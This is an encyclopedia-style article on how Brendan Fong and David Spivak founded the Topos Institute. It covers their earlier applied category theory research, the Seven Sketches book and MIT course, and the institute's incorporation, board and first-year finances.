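# The Founding of the Topos Institute by Brendan Fong and David Spivak

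## Category theory and the founders' work before 2018

The Topos Institute is a nonprofit research institute in Berkeley, California, that develops applied category theory, a branch of mathematics for describing how parts combine into systems. Its founders, Brendan Fong and David Spivak, are mathematicians who had worked together at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They began planning the institute in late 2018, incorporated it in October 2019 and opened it on 1 January 2021. Both had come to applied category theory years earlier, mostly for reasons outside mathematics. Spivak wanted people to make better decisions together, and Fong worried about climate change.

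### Categories, functors and compositionality

A category is a collection of objects and arrows between them, with a rule for composing two arrows into one when the first ends at the object where the second begins. Every object has an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow it is composed with unchanged. In a chain of three arrows, the result is the same whichever neighbouring pair is composed first. The definition requires nothing else, and it covers a great deal because it does not specify what the objects and arrows are.

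A company can be modeled as a category with two objects, Employee and Department. An arrow "works in" runs from Employee to Department, and an arrow "manager" runs from Employee back to Employee. Following "manager" and then "works in" gives another arrow from Employee to Department, which takes each employee to their manager's department.

A functor maps the objects and arrows of one category to those of another. It preserves identities, and it sends the composite of two arrows to the composite of their images. The most important target here is the category whose objects are sets and whose arrows are functions. A functor from the company category to this one assigns a set of people, a set of departments and, for each arrow, a function that looks up the corresponding value, such as a person's manager. The functions for "manager" and "works in" determine the function for "department of one's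 manager".

This is a small case of compositionality, the property that one can describe a whole from its parts and how they fit together. In his doctoral thesis, *The Algebra of Open and Interconnected Systems*, Fong (2016) takes the principle from the study of language, where the meaning of an expression depends on the meanings of its parts and the rules that combine them. Its mathematical form needs a collection of expressions, a collection of meanings, and a map between them that respects how things combine, which in Fong's thesis is a functor.

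Category theory began in 1945 as a way to formalise relationships between mathematical objects. Fong's thesis names the computer scientist Joseph Goguen and the biologist Robert Rosen as leaders of efforts from the 1960s to apply it to other fields, and credits Robert Walters, Nicoletta Sabadini and their collaborators with later work on circuits and automata. *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?* (Wolchover 2026) traces the more recent wave to several sources. The physicist Bob Coecke applied categories to quantum mechanics in the 2000s. John Baez, a mathematical physicist at the University of California, Riverside, called in 2011 for a "green" mathematics of the biosphere. Spivak, in Wolchover's account, came to applied category theory independently, by thinking about databases.

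### Spivak: from a book on complexity to databases

Spivak finished his doctorate in pure geometry at Berkeley in 2007. That year he read *The Moment of Complexity*, Mark C. Taylor's book about the spread of networks, and he dates his applied work from that reading in *A 15-year history of my research program, in 10 minutes* (Topos Institute, 2022). In *A networked world*, Spivak (2015) recalls realizing that the World Wide Web had given the planet something like a brain, and thinking "we've got to steer this thing!" He saw a coming emergency in Taylor's point that growing complexity makes the world harder to understand, because a group has to agree on the facts in order to steer.

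This led him to seek a precise mathematical account of information, in the sense of meaning that people can use. Claude Shannon's standard theory of information did not help, because it deliberately sets meaning aside. He also wanted to know how two people whose brains are wired differently manage to share an idea, and how a group could come to understand something through many small exchanges of this kind. The first solid result was a theory of databases, which he worked on because databases are where information is stored.

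Spivak (2010), in *Functorial Data Migration*, treats a database schema, the plan of its tables and the links between them, as a category. Each table is an object and each column is an arrow to the table where its values live. The data are a functor from the schema to sets. One of the paper's examples is a company with three employees and two departments:

| Employee | Manager | Works in |
|---|---|---|
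| David Hilbert | Alan Turing | Sales |
| Bertrand Russell | Bertrand Russell | Production |
| Alan Turing | Alan Turing | Sales |

The functor sends Employee to the set of three people, Department to the set {Sales, Production}, and "works in" to the function in the last column. A schema can also contain equations between paths. Here Spivak requires that "manager" followed by "works in" equal "works in", so that employees work in the same department as their managers. Hilbert satisfies this equation because he and his manager, Turing, both work in Sales. If Turing moved to Production and Hilbert stayed in Sales, the table would break the equation and no longer count as data on that schema. Spivak argued that such rules belong in the schema, though programmers often leave them to the application that uses the database.

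The approach is useful when there are two schemas. If the payroll office has its own schema, with tables Staff and Unit and one arrow, "answers to", from Staff to Unit, a functor F from the payroll schema to the company schema can send Staff to Employee, Unit to Department, and "answers to" to the path "manager, then works in". The company's data are already a functor from the company schema to sets. Applying F first and then that functor gives a functor from the payroll schema to sets, which is a complete payroll database. In it, Hilbert and Turing answer to Sales and Russell answers to Production. The data move from company to payroll, opposite to the direction of F. Spivak calls this operation the pullback and writes it Δ.

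Data can also move in the direction of F in two standard ways, called the left and right adjoints of Δ. A smaller example shows the difference. The company schema now has only Employee, Department and "works in", and the payroll schema has a single table, Staff, which F sends to Employee. Pulling back then gives only a list of three names. Someone who has only that list may want to build a company database from it.

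The left adjoint, Σ, produces three employees and three departments, one placeholder per person (such as "Hilbert's department"), because nothing in the list justifies treating any two departments as the same. The right adjoint, Π, produces three employees and a single department that holds everyone. Neither recovers Sales and Production, which the list does not contain. These answers are canonical because of two one-to-one correspondences between maps, where a map of databases is a function on each table that respects the links. For any list X and any company database J, maps from Σ(X) to J correspond one to one with maps from X to Δ(J), because once each employee has a destination in J, the links determine where the placeholder departments go. Maps from J to Π(X) correspond one to one with maps from Δ(J) to X, because Π(X) has only one department, so the only choice is where to send the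 employees.

On larger schemas these operations become ones that database programmers use every day. In Spivak's example, one table lists three people's names and social security numbers, another lists four people's names and salaries, and a functor sends both to a single wide table. Σ gives their union, which has seven rows, with placeholders wherever a number or a salary is unknown. Π gives their join, which *Algebraic Data Integration* (2015) describes as forming all twelve pairs of rows (a product) and keeping those in which the names agree (a filter). The result contains two people, Sue Smith and Alice Jones.

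Less of this was new than Spivak first thought. In his 2015 essay, he says he later found that the idea of databases as categories was "originally due to Rosebrugh and others". *Functorial Data Migration* (2010) cites earlier categorical models, most of which used a richer structure called a sketch, and argues that plain categories are easier to learn and better at moving data. It also says that the migration functors did not seem to have appeared in the database literature. That appears to have overstated their novelty, since *Relational Foundations For Functorial Data Migration* (2012) credits Robert Rosebrugh and his colleagues with Σ and Π. The 2012 paper counts as its own advances the recognition of Δ as their adjoint, a query language, and a way to run the operations in ordinary relational databases.

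### Ologs, a book and a company

Spivak intended databases as a means for ordinary people, and scientists above all, to write down what they knew in a form that others could link to. Since most people do not know what a category is, he gave them text boxes for objects and labelled arrows for morphisms. "A person has a mother" becomes an arrow from a box for persons to a box for mothers. He called such a diagram an olog, short for "ontology log" and modelled on "blog". An olog looks like a concept map, but it has enough rules to work as a database schema, so its author can fill it with examples.

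In the network he imagined, each person would have an olog, and each pair of people who talked would have a smaller one for their common ground. He expected that people whose picture of the world led to good predictions would attract links, while people who believed fictions would find little to connect to. In 2008 he wished he could sit down with Barack Obama and Sarah Palin and olog their platforms. He acknowledges in the essay that this was a hope. The essay describes work with academics, in materials science for example, but no adoption by the public.

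Ologs also had a mathematical limit. Each step in a recipe is itself a small recipe, and Spivak could not get an olog to express that nesting properly. He turned to operads, which are like categories except that an arrow can start from several objects at once. An operad can describe how several boxes wired together form a larger box, which can itself be part of a still larger one.

The work was a career risk for Spivak, who reports that he received no job offers after his first postdoctoral post, at the University of Oregon. A programme officer at the Office of Naval Research, who had a doctorate in algebraic geometry, unexpectedly offered him a grant. The grant and help from the mathematician Haynes Miller and others allowed him to continue. According to a Lifeboat Foundation biography, he joined the MIT mathematics department as a postdoctoral associate in 2010 and became a research scientist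 there in 2013.

At MIT, Spivak wrote a textbook for scientists new to category theory. A 2013 draft, *Category theory for scientists (Old version)*, already presents the three migration functors as enough for almost all the basic database operations. MIT Press published the finished book, *Category Theory for the Sciences*, in 2014. The database work also led to a company, Conexus AI, which Spivak founded with Ryan Wisnesky and Eric Daimler, in 2016 according to the Lifeboat Foundation. Conexus does data integration, combining databases that have different schemas, which is the problem the 2010 paper addressed.

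### Fong: systems with loose ends

Fong was born in Adelaide and took a joint undergraduate degree in Singapore and Australia. Mozilla's *Advancing the future of the internet by making math more inclusive* adds that he studied with Baez before going to Oxford for his doctorate. By March 2012, Fong and Baez had a joint paper on Markov processes, which are systems that change at random in a way that depends only on their present state. The Aperiodical's *A Noether Theorem for Markov Processes* (2012) reported on the paper.

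Baez had moved to the Centre for Quantum Technologies in Singapore in 2010. He writes in *Azimuth Project News* that he had more time to think there and decided to do something about climate change. He started the Azimuth Project, a meeting point for scientists and engineers who wanted to apply mathematics to environmental problems. The project drew in Fong, who says in a note to a 2025 interview, FreakTakes' *A Category Theory-Inspired BBN*, that climate change, by way of Azimuth, made him want to go to graduate school.

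In the preface to his thesis, Fong asks why mathematics works so well in physics and so poorly in biology. He pursues the answer that physicists can often study a system in isolation, while biologists must study systems that belong to larger ones, such as a heart in a body or an ant in a colony. These systems are open, meaning that they have points where they connect to their surroundings, which are made up of other systems. A science of open systems therefore needs a precise account of how they join together.

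Fong pictures an open system as a box with terminals where one can take measurements. The system's behaviour is the set of all combinations of measurements that it allows. For a resistor, the measurements are the electric potential and the current at each end. Conservation of charge requires the current entering one end to equal the current leaving the other, and Ohm's law requires that current to equal the potential difference divided by the resistance. The resistor's behaviour is the set of all combinations that satisfy both laws.

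To join two systems at a terminal is to declare that the variables there are the same. Take a 2-ohm resistor between points A and B and a 3-ohm resistor between B and C, with current counted from A towards C. Write a, b and c for the potentials and I for the current. The separate behaviours are

I = (a − b)/2 and I = (b − c)/3,

and sharing the terminal B means that b and I have the same values in both. Adding 2I = a − b to 3I = b − c gives 5I = a − c. The middle point has dropped out, and what remains is the behaviour of a single 5-ohm resistor. With 10 volts at A and 0 at C, the current is 2 amperes and the potential at B is 6 volts.

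Any electronics student knows this result. Fong's contribution was a general method that covers circuits, chemical reaction networks, signal-flow diagrams and other network diagrams. He represents a circuit by its set of nodes, with one map marking the inputs and another marking the outputs. Mathematicians call such a pair of maps into a common set a cospan. Fong then "decorates" the set of nodes with the circuit itself. To compose two decorated cospans, one glues the outputs of one to the inputs of the other, so the two resistors above, with two nodes each, become a circuit with three nodes. Open circuits are now the arrows of a category, and what Fong calls the black box functor maps circuits to their behaviours. Because it is a functor, gluing circuits and then solving gives the same answer as solving each piece and then combining the solutions.

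A plain category only allows systems to be joined end to end, but real networks branch. Fong therefore works with hypergraph categories, which have extra structure for placing systems side by side and for joining any number of terminals at one point. The thesis credits Walters and Aurelio Carboni with the definition. Others had already used cospans, and Fong added the decorations. Decorated cospans cannot produce every hypergraph category, and much of the thesis develops a stronger version that can.

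Fong wrote the chapters on foundations himself and the one on circuits with Baez, who supervised the thesis together with Coecke and Robert Ghrist. Baez (2016), in *A Compositional Framework for Markov Processes*, reports that he, Fong and another student, Blake Pollard, had extended the method to Markov processes during a visit to Singapore the previous summer. *Open Systems* (2020), a later work on the same theme, has a chapter on Fong's theorem.

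### Working together at MIT

By the middle of the decade, Spivak and Fong were working on closely related mathematics. Spivak's wiring diagrams, in which small boxes with ports connect inside a larger one, come from an operad of cospans. In his thesis, Fong cites these diagrams and describes the operad framework as more general than his own. Their professional circles also overlapped. Spivak wrote his 2015 essay ahead of a workshop in Turin where he was to meet Baez, and published it on the Azimuth blog.

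Fong was at the University of Pennsylvania from September 2016, according to his Oxford page, *Brendan Fong*. He held postdoctoral posts there and then at MIT, in systems engineering and mathematics. He was working with Spivak by November 2017, when the two posted a paper with Rémy Tuyéras. The MIT addresses on the paper come from a May 2019 revision, so it is unclear from them whether Fong had already moved when it first appeared. In *What invites us into collective inquiry?*, Fong and Spivak (2025) trace much of their vision for Topos to doing research together in the rooms of the MIT mathematics department.

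In *Backprop as Functor* (2017), written with Tuyéras and with funding from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, Fong and Spivak brought the same habit to machine learning. They asked whether two learning algorithms joined end to end form a learning algorithm. With the usual ingredients, they do not. Suppose the first algorithm learns a function from A to B, the second learns a function from B to C, and the training data consist of inputs in A with correct answers in C. The second algorithm can train on those answers, but the first has no target because the data contain no correct answers in B.

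"Backprop as Functor" adds a missing ingredient, a request function, which takes the current input and the correct answer and returns the input that would have served better. For example, suppose one learner multiplies its input by 2 and passes the result to another that multiplies by 3, and the pair is trained on input 1 with correct answer 5. The output is 6, which is too high by 1. With half the squared error as the error measure, the second learner's request function takes the intermediate value 2, subtracts the slope of the error there, which is 3, and returns −1. This becomes the target for the first learner, whose output was 2, and gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves its multiplier from 2 to 1.7. Gradient descent on the whole chain at once also gives 1.7.

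This agreement follows from the paper's main theorem, which is the same kind of statement as the one about resistors. Under a mild condition on the error measure, gradient descent is a functor from differentiable functions with adjustable parameters to learning algorithms, so composing and then training gives the same result as training and then composing.

Spivak presented the work at Oxford in February 2018. The preprint of his and Fong's textbook, *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (2018), came out in March. Their *Hypergraph Categories* (2018), which took up the central structure of Fong's thesis, followed in June.

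## Seven Sketches in Compositionality, the book and the MIT course

*Seven Sketches* began as notes for a short course. In 2018, Fong and Spivak gave seven 90-minute lectures on applications of category theory during MIT's four-week January term, the Independent Activities Period. Anyone could attend without signing up. In their entry in MIT's *IAP 2018 Activities by Sponsor*, they promised course notes "that we hope will become a book", and the preprint was out by March.

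They kept revising it that year. In the April preface, which Baez (2018) copied into his *Diary*, they promised many exercises. The October version has about 240, with solutions at the back. In April they also wrote that there seemed to be no introductory material on monoidal categories, which are categories with a way of placing things side by side, but by October they had found two exceptions.

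Cambridge University Press published the book in July 2019 as *An Invitation to Applied Category Theory* (Fong and Spivak, 2019), swapping its title and subtitle. The free version keeps the old title, and Spivak offers it on his website for personal use.

### The 2019 course

Fong and Spivak taught the material again as course 18.S097 in January 2019, this time from the book and for credit. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Syllabus*, the course lasted three weeks, had no prerequisites and spent two one-hour lectures on each of the seven chapters. Problem sets made up three quarters of the grade and class participation the rest.

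Thirty-five students enrolled, most of them undergraduates. About half studied mathematics and a fifth studied electrical engineering and computer science. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Instructor Insights*, Spivak recalls that around 20 students usually stayed after the lecture to ask questions and talk. Some of the homework only checked definitions, such as by asking how many functors there are from a two-element order to itself. There are three, because a functor between orders is a map that preserves the order, so it can leave both elements in place, send both to the lower one or send both to the upper one. Other problems asked students to find a concept from the course in their own field. Spivak says the answers often interested the instructors, "though perhaps not quite as much as we would have hoped". He also thought the pace was too fast. They covered the whole book in 14 hours, and he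 thought 21 or 28 would have been better.

MIT OpenCourseWare, the university's free archive of teaching materials, has the recordings. Fong and Spivak shared the chapters. In *Chapter 7*, for instance, Spivak gives the first lecture and Fong the second. The 2018 lectures were also recorded, but the fourth recording is missing. On the Category Theory Zulip, a discussion server, one of the lecturers blamed a technical problem and recommended the 2019 set because "I think we got better".

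### Seven applications

Fong and Spivak do not define a category until chapter 3. Each chapter starts from a practical problem and introduces the mathematics it needs. Each chapter gets harder as it goes on, but the next starts gently again, so a reader who gets lost near the end of one can move on. Fong and Spivak wrote for a wide audience, from a high school student who has not seen calculus to a retired programmer who finds the usual books impenetrable.

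Chapter 1 is about orders and about wholes with properties that their parts lack. Chapter 2 deals with resources, such as the ingredients of a pie. An order records whether one resource can turn into another, and a monoidal structure allows two such conversions to run side by side. Recording a number, such as a cost or a distance, instead of a yes or no is an example of enrichment. Chapter 3 covers databases as functors and the migration of data between them.

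Chapter 4 is about several teams designing parts of one product. Each team knows what its part can deliver for a given supply of resources, and a profunctor expresses this precisely. Composing the profunctors shows whether the whole project is feasible. Chapter 5 covers signal flow graphs, which engineers draw for systems that add, copy and amplify signals. Each diagram translates into a matrix, and a short list of rules for redrawing diagrams is enough to prove that two of them do the same thing. The categories behind these diagrams are called props.

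Chapter 6 returns to electric circuits, using Spivak's operads and the hypergraph categories from Fong's thesis. Chapter 7 opens with the question of how to prove that a machine is safe. The answer uses sheaves and toposes, which provide a logic where a statement can be true over some periods and false over others.

Much of this is the authors' own research, and in the preface they call the book "unashamedly, our take on the subject".

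### The opening example

Three points, A, B and C, could be sites on a power grid or people who might infect one another. A system is a way of linking them. Links work in both directions, and they chain, so a system that links A to B and B to C also links A to C. That leaves five possible systems.

| System | Does it link A to C? |
|---|---|
| No links | false |
| A–B only | false |
| B–C only | false |
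| A–C only | true |
| All three points | true |

The right-hand column is a map from systems to truth values, which Fong and Spivak call Φ.

Systems and truth values both have an order. For systems, S ≤ T means that T has every link S has. For truth values, false ≤ true. The join of two elements, written ∨, is the smallest element at or above both. For truth values, the join is the ordinary "or". For systems, the join combines the links of both and adds any that follow by chaining.

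Let S be the system with only the link A–B, and T the system with only B–C. Testing each system and then joining the answers gives

Φ(S) ∨ Φ(T) = false ∨ false = false.

Joining the systems first gives a different result. S ∨ T links A to B and B to C, so it links all three points, and

Φ(S ∨ T) = true.

Φ therefore does not preserve joins. It does preserve order, because adding links to a system never breaks one that is already there, and this limits how far wrong it can go. S and T both lie at or below S ∨ T, so Φ(S) and Φ(T) both lie at or below Φ(S ∨ T). Hence, for any two systems,

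Φ(S) ∨ Φ(T) ≤ Φ(S ∨ T).

Someone who combines the separate answers can miss a link but can never invent one.

When the two sides of this inequality differ, Fong and Spivak call this a generative effect, a term and an idea they take from earlier work by Elie Adam. Neither system links A to C on its own, but joining them does. This surprises only an observer who has discarded information, and here Φ ignores B, where the two systems meet. In the book's version, two local authorities are looking for a route of contagion between an infected person and a vulnerable one. Each can truthfully report finding none, even though their combined raw data contain one. This problem did not arise with the resistors in Fong's thesis, because his description of each one kept the potential and the current at the shared terminal.

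The chapter then introduces adjoints, which can show when such surprises cannot happen. A right adjoint to Φ would be a map g from truth values back to systems such that Φ(S) ≤ v exactly when S ≤ g(v). Any map with a right adjoint preserves all joins. Φ has no right adjoint, because g(false) would have to be the largest system that does not link A to C, and no such system exists. It would have to contain both "A–B only" and "B–C only", since neither links A to C, but the only system that contains both does link them.

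### Baez's online course and the events of 2018

Baez began teaching the book online in late March 2018, on the forum of his Azimuth Project. He explains in *Lecture 1* that he had grown bored with superficial exchanges on his social media posts and wanted better conversations. He wrote short lectures four days a week and set puzzles, and participants discussed their answers. About 150 people had registered at the start, more than 250 by 11 April, and more than 300 by 28 May, when he gave the figure in Baez (2018), *Applied Category Theory*. Registration was free, so these numbers indicate interest rather than how many people worked through the material.

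Baez had allowed himself at most six months for the seven chapters. *Lectures on Applied Category Theory* (Baez, 2023), which he put back online after the forum closed, stops at chapter 4. The course still helped Fong and Spivak, who thank him in their October preface for "generating tons of great feedback".

Baez warned his students to expect little from him between 23 April and 5 May, when he, Fong and Spivak would be in Leiden, in the Netherlands, for Applied Category Theory 2018. Fong was one of the five organisers of the event, which consisted of a school for early-career researchers and a workshop. Baez (2017) explained in *The Adjoint School* that the school started online in January and then met in Leiden for a week. Its students worked with mentors in four groups, on chemical reaction networks, causality, interconnected systems, and language and cognition. At the workshop the following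 week, Spivak spoke about a temporal logic for dynamical systems, a subject close to chapter 7 of the book.

Leiden was the first in a series of annual conferences, but Baez's *Lecture 2* (2018) lists earlier meetings on the subject at Riverside in November 2017 and at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in March 2018. On the Applied Category Theory website, the organisers quote a complaint from a still earlier workshop, at Dagstuhl in Germany, that people see category theorists "only as reconstructing the things they knew already". They replied that restating known results in a common language is how knowledge gets from one discipline to another. That is a fair defence if the knowledge does then reach other disciplines, but others have been slow to adopt the language. Eight years later, Amar Hadzihasanovic of Tallinn University of Technology told Wolchover that when category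 theorists offer people a better-founded version of a model they already use, those people ask how long it is going to take.

The field also got a journal, *Compositionality*. Fong, Nina Otter and Joshua Tan settled the last details in Leiden and announced it on 6 May 2018 in a notice that Baez (2018) posted. The journal charges neither authors nor readers. Spivak joined the editorial board, and the first volume appeared in December 2019.

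Baez had wanted to call the journal "Applied Category Theory", a name that was already causing arguments. In one of his lectures he had written that the term mainly meant applications outside computer science. Tom Leinster, a mathematician at Edinburgh, objected in the comments under Baez's May post that computer science was the subject's most conspicuous success. He compared leaving it out to declaring that "Californians" means people from California who are not called John. Baez conceded the point. He had only meant to warn the many programmers who had registered that the course would not cover the parts of category theory they used.

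The argument started again in September over an introduction by Tai-Danae Bradley, *What is Applied Category Theory?* (2018), which grew largely out of the Leiden school and recommends *Seven Sketches*. Todd Trimble, another category theorist, complained that the notes covered a tiny part of what deserved to be called applied category theory. He later apologised for his tone and said that he objected mostly to the title. He would not have minded something like "An Invitation to Applied Category Theory", which was already the subtitle of *Seven Sketches*.

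### Reviews

David Jaz Myers, then a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins, reviewed the Cambridge edition for the Mathematical Association of America and found it clear and entertaining. An undergraduate with a background in mathematical biology had read a preprint with him for a semester and chose to continue afterwards. Myers liked how string diagrams, which look like beads on strings, recur in four chapters as flow charts, design constraints, signal flow graphs and circuits. He wrote that readers should expect tools for thinking, not grand theorems that solve open problems in other fields.

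Myers criticized the book's coverage. The Yoneda lemma, a central theorem of category theory, appears only in its version for orders. Fong and Spivak define general limits and colimits but do little with them. Myers most regretted the absence of homology, a method for detecting holes in shapes. Category theory developed around it, and analysts now apply it to data, so it would have suited the book's plan.

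Stöger (2021), a crystallographer at TU Wien, was harsher in *An Invitation to Applied Category Theory*, his review for *Acta Crystallographica*. He found some of the real-world examples far-fetched. He thought they did little to deepen anyone's understanding of chemistry, for example, and served mainly to make abstract ideas less frightening. He also thought the unusual order of topics, with enriched categories before categories, could make readers lose sight of the big picture. He listed mistakes, including wrong or missing solutions to exercises, which matter in a book that people use to teach themselves.

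Stöger thought the book was probably too "fluffy" for trained mathematicians, but he highly recommended it to crystallographers who know some discrete mathematics, enjoy mathematical thinking and have ample time for the exercises. Cambridge University Press quotes "highly recommended" on its page for the book and leaves out the conditions.

Both reviewers describe the book as an engaging introduction that gives readers only a limited grounding in the subject. Fong and Spivak claimed no more than this, saying in the preface that they give "merely" a taste of each topic.

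### The book and the decision to found an institute

Planning for the institute began in late 2018, so the second MIT course and the Cambridge edition both fell within the planning period. The overlap is coincidental, and the founders give other reasons for starting the institute. Fong told FreakTakes that one reason was that he and his colleagues saw no other way to work every day with the top people in their field. He said university departments often want breadth and do not hire people who would make a team. The account of the founding in Topos Institute's *Spring 2021 Report* (2021) mentions ten months of "vision setting and community building" but not the book or the course.

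Topos Institute's *Case Study*, a page about opening mathematics to everyone, is the closest the institute comes to connecting the book and the recorded MIT lectures with its founding. The page presents them as earlier work of this kind by the founders and adds that "Topos continues this work". This makes them forerunners of the institute's teaching, but the page does not say that they led to its founding.

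The book and the institute also have similar aims. Fong and Spivak signed the preface of *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* in October 2018, shortly before planning for the institute began. In a personal note at the end of the preface, they wrote that they wanted to apply category theory outside mathematics in the hope, "perhaps naively", that it could help people solve their big problems together. They suggested that readers invite someone from an under-represented minority to their study group, or design software that helps people relate to one another, and asked to hear from anyone who did something like this.

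## From a plan in 2018 to a registered nonprofit

Fong and Spivak began planning an institute within about two months of signing that preface. The founding date is less clear, because Topos has given several. Idealist's *Topos Institute*, a profile on a website for nonprofit jobs, is written from the institute's point of view. Topos also described its beginnings in its spring 2021 report and in an annual report, Topos Institute's *The Journey So Far, and The Path Ahead* (2022). Letters from the IRS (2020) and the California Franchise Tax Board (*Exempt Acknowledgement Letter*, 2020) give the day from which the institute was exempt from income tax.

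| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Topos "founded" | Idealist |
| About December 2018 | Planning starts, ten months before incorporation | Topos Institute, spring 2021 |
| October 2019 | Incorporation | Topos Institute, spring 2021 |
| 9 October 2019 | Tax exemption takes effect | IRS; California Franchise Tax Board |
| November 2019 | Incorporation | Topos Institute, September 2022 |

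Topos very probably became a legal entity on 9 October 2019, the date its federal tax exemption took effect. The IRS normally backdates an exemption to the day an organisation was formed, if the organisation applies within 27 months. It issued the exemption letter in January 2020. California's letter followed in June, but it adds little evidence about the date, since the Franchise Tax Board explains in it that the state exemption date is generally the same as the federal one.

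The November 2019 date is probably a mistake. In its annual report, Topos Institute writes that it incorporated "as a 501(c)(3) non-profit organization" that month, which combines two separate steps, incorporation under state law and exemption from federal tax as a charity under section 501(c)(3). Topos may have applied for the exemption in November. The reference number on the IRS letter contains the digits 331, which in IRS numbering usually stand for a day of the year, and the 331st day of 2019 was 27 November.

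"Founded in November 2018" can therefore only mean that Fong and Spivak started work on the idea then, because until October 2019 there was no organisation that could sign a contract, employ anyone or accept a tax-deductible gift. Ten months of planning before October 2019 would put the start in December 2018, but the one-month difference could easily be rounding. Fong (2021), in *Welcome to the Topos Blog*, also uses a much later starting point, calling January 2021 the institute's "official Day 1".

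### Reasons for an independent institute

In a 2025 interview with FreakTakes, Fong explained why Topos is not part of a university. He was speaking more than six years after the planning began, as a chief executive using the interview to recruit. The only reason he explicitly gave for starting Topos was the wish for a close team, which is hard to form in departments that hire for breadth.

Fong makes two other points when the interviewer asks how Topos differs from a university. He says that academic careers reward individuals, through postdoctoral posts, tenure and prizes. He also thinks universities cannot build and maintain technology for the long term, because academics have little incentive to look after software and its users. He does not say whether these points mattered to the founders in 2018.

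One alternative, a research centre inside a university, could have addressed the problem of breadth, since a centre exists to bring people together around one subject. It would have helped less with careers, because its members would still have needed papers and prizes in their own names to get their next jobs. Fong also disliked the model. When the interviewer suggested calling Topos a "center of excellence outside the university", Fong objected that people associate the term with ideas and not with technology.

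Fong's claim about software is too strong if it covers building as well as upkeep. AlgebraicJulia, the open-source modelling software that later became one of Topos's main projects, existed before the institute opened. In *Topos in 2021* (2021), a set of staff recollections published by the institute, Sophie Libkind says she was just getting into Catlab, one of AlgebraicJulia's packages, in December 2020. Topos did its own early work on the software under a contract from the Georgia Institute of Technology, with collaborators at two other universities, according to the institute's spring 2021 report. Academics were clearly able to write software of this kind. Fong's point about incentives is more plausible when applied to whether they would have kept it working for ten years.

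Another option was a start-up, and Spivak had already co-founded one, the data integration company Conexus. Fong told FreakTakes that Topos can take on deeper technical risks than a start-up and does not have to organise itself around what is best for investors. The interviewer added that firms with venture capital often need a market worth about a billion dollars and prefer risks that they can mostly resolve within a couple of years. This is a good argument against a start-up for research whose main product is a theorem or a free tool, but it is weaker for data integration, where a company already existed, and Fong says that investment in "certain products" might one day be part of the institute's funding.

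The founders could also have stayed at MIT, where their work together was already going well. But Fong's postdoctoral post was temporary, and a group that depends on successive grants can seldom promise its members long-term jobs. The institute has also received most of its money from grants, but independence let the founders decide whom to hire and what to count as success. Fong says he does not want Topos to be measured by its publications, a choice that would have been hard for a group inside a mathematics department to make.

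The move also meant doing work that a university's administration normally does. In Topos Institute's 2021 recollections, Fong lists some of what he had to learn in his first year: health insurance law, how to account for overheads on government contracts, how to furnish an office cheaply, and how to design a hiring process.

Topos described itself differently in the documents closest to the founding. Its first Form 990, the public tax return that US nonprofits file, covers the year to September 2020 and lists four levels of activity: fundamental research, tool building, frameworks ready for application, and public understanding. Tool building includes software, platforms and programming languages, which fits what Fong later said about software. In his June 2021 blog post, Fong writes that tools are what their users make of them, and that every part of society must have a voice in creating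 them.

Neither text contains complaints about university departments or careers. This is only weak evidence against the 2025 account, because Topos was writing for the public and had little reason to discuss academic hiring. Public benefit was part of the case for Topos from the start, but the evidence for the criticism of universities is Fong's memory.

### Tish Tanski

Fong and Spivak had spent most of their careers as researchers, but Tish Tanski brought experience in running research institutes. She met Spivak by chance at a wedding in early 2019, a few months into the planning. She had never worked in mathematics or information technology and had not heard of category theory. Fong tells the story in Topos Institute's *Join Topos as a senior leader in finance and operations!* (2022) and says she quickly understood what the institute was for.

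Tanski had run the Maine Science and Technology Commission and launched an autism research programme at Harvard Medical School. She had also been president of the Association of Independent Research Institutes, so she knew the kind of organisation the founders wanted to create. In a job advertisement, Fong credits her with helping to define the mission as well as to build the institute. Tanski describes her role similarly in the Topos Institute recollections, saying that she worked with Fong and Spivak to "help envision the future" and to build the administration that supports everything else.

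Neither account gives the month Tanski took charge of operations. Topos had no employees before October 2020, so she must have done any earlier work as a volunteer or outside contractor. She remained in New England when the institute opened in California. By May 2022, Fong was looking for a director of finance and operations to work in the Berkeley office, with Tanski staying on as a consultant.

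### The first board

The founding board had three members. Spivak, the only one of the institute's founders among them, was secretary and treasurer. Ilyas Khan, the chair, was the founder and chief executive of Cambridge Quantum Computing and had been the founding chair of the Stephen Hawking Foundation. The third member, Edward Kmett, was a senior researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He was also prominent in the development of Haskell, a programming language whose users borrow heavily from category theory.

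Fong was chief executive but had no seat on the board, so Khan and Kmett could together outvote Spivak. This gave people outside the founding pair formal control of the institute. In its first return, Topos Institute reported that board work took Spivak an average of only five hours a week, Khan two and Kmett one, all unpaid.

Fong told FreakTakes that the founding board, and Khan in particular, had provided "mentorship, courage, and connections" as well as resources. Those resources included an office.

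### Why Berkeley

The most concrete clue to why Topos Institute chose Berkeley is in its first return. In a schedule for dealings with insiders, Topos discloses that Khan leased it part of his office on Shattuck Avenue, in the city centre, for one dollar a year. Topos had that address by June 2020, when the Franchise Tax Board wrote to it there. In January, the IRS had sent its letter to a lawyer in San Francisco.

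The lease explains the institute's address but may not explain why the founders chose Berkeley. Khan may have offered the space because they had already chosen the city, or the offer may have led them to choose it. Spivak had earned his doctorate there, and Kmett's employer was in the city. In 2025, Fong praised Berkeley and Oxford as communities in which to find open-minded funders, but he was describing how things had turned out and did not give this as the original reason.

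Spivak spent the first half of 2021 in Boston and went west in June. At the end of that month, Fong announced that the Berkeley and Oxford offices were opening, though there were still boxes to unpack.

### A year without employees

For its first accounting year, 1 October 2019 to 30 September 2020, the Topos Institute reported revenue of $256,371, all from contributions and grants, and expenses of $89,299. It paid no salaries and estimated that it had seven volunteers.

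| Spending in fiscal 2020 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Management and general | $54,726 | 61% |
| Fundraising | $23,520 | 26% |
| Programmes | $11,053 | 12% |

Programmes are the activities a charity exists to carry out, in this case research, software and education. In a first year without staff, spending only 12% on them mostly reflects the founders' spending on setting up the organisation, though it would be alarmingly low for an established institute. Nearly nine tenths of the total, about $79,000, went on fees to outside professionals, including $25,000 for organisational strategy and $12,500 for communications. The figures also leave out most of the work, because accounts of this kind do not assign a monetary value to volunteers' time.

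Fong and Spivak were still at MIT during Topos's first year (in December 2021, Fong wrote that they had left a year earlier). This allowed Topos to save most of what it raised, and it finished the year with net assets of $169,072. It also makes Topos look more like a side project that year than a working institute.

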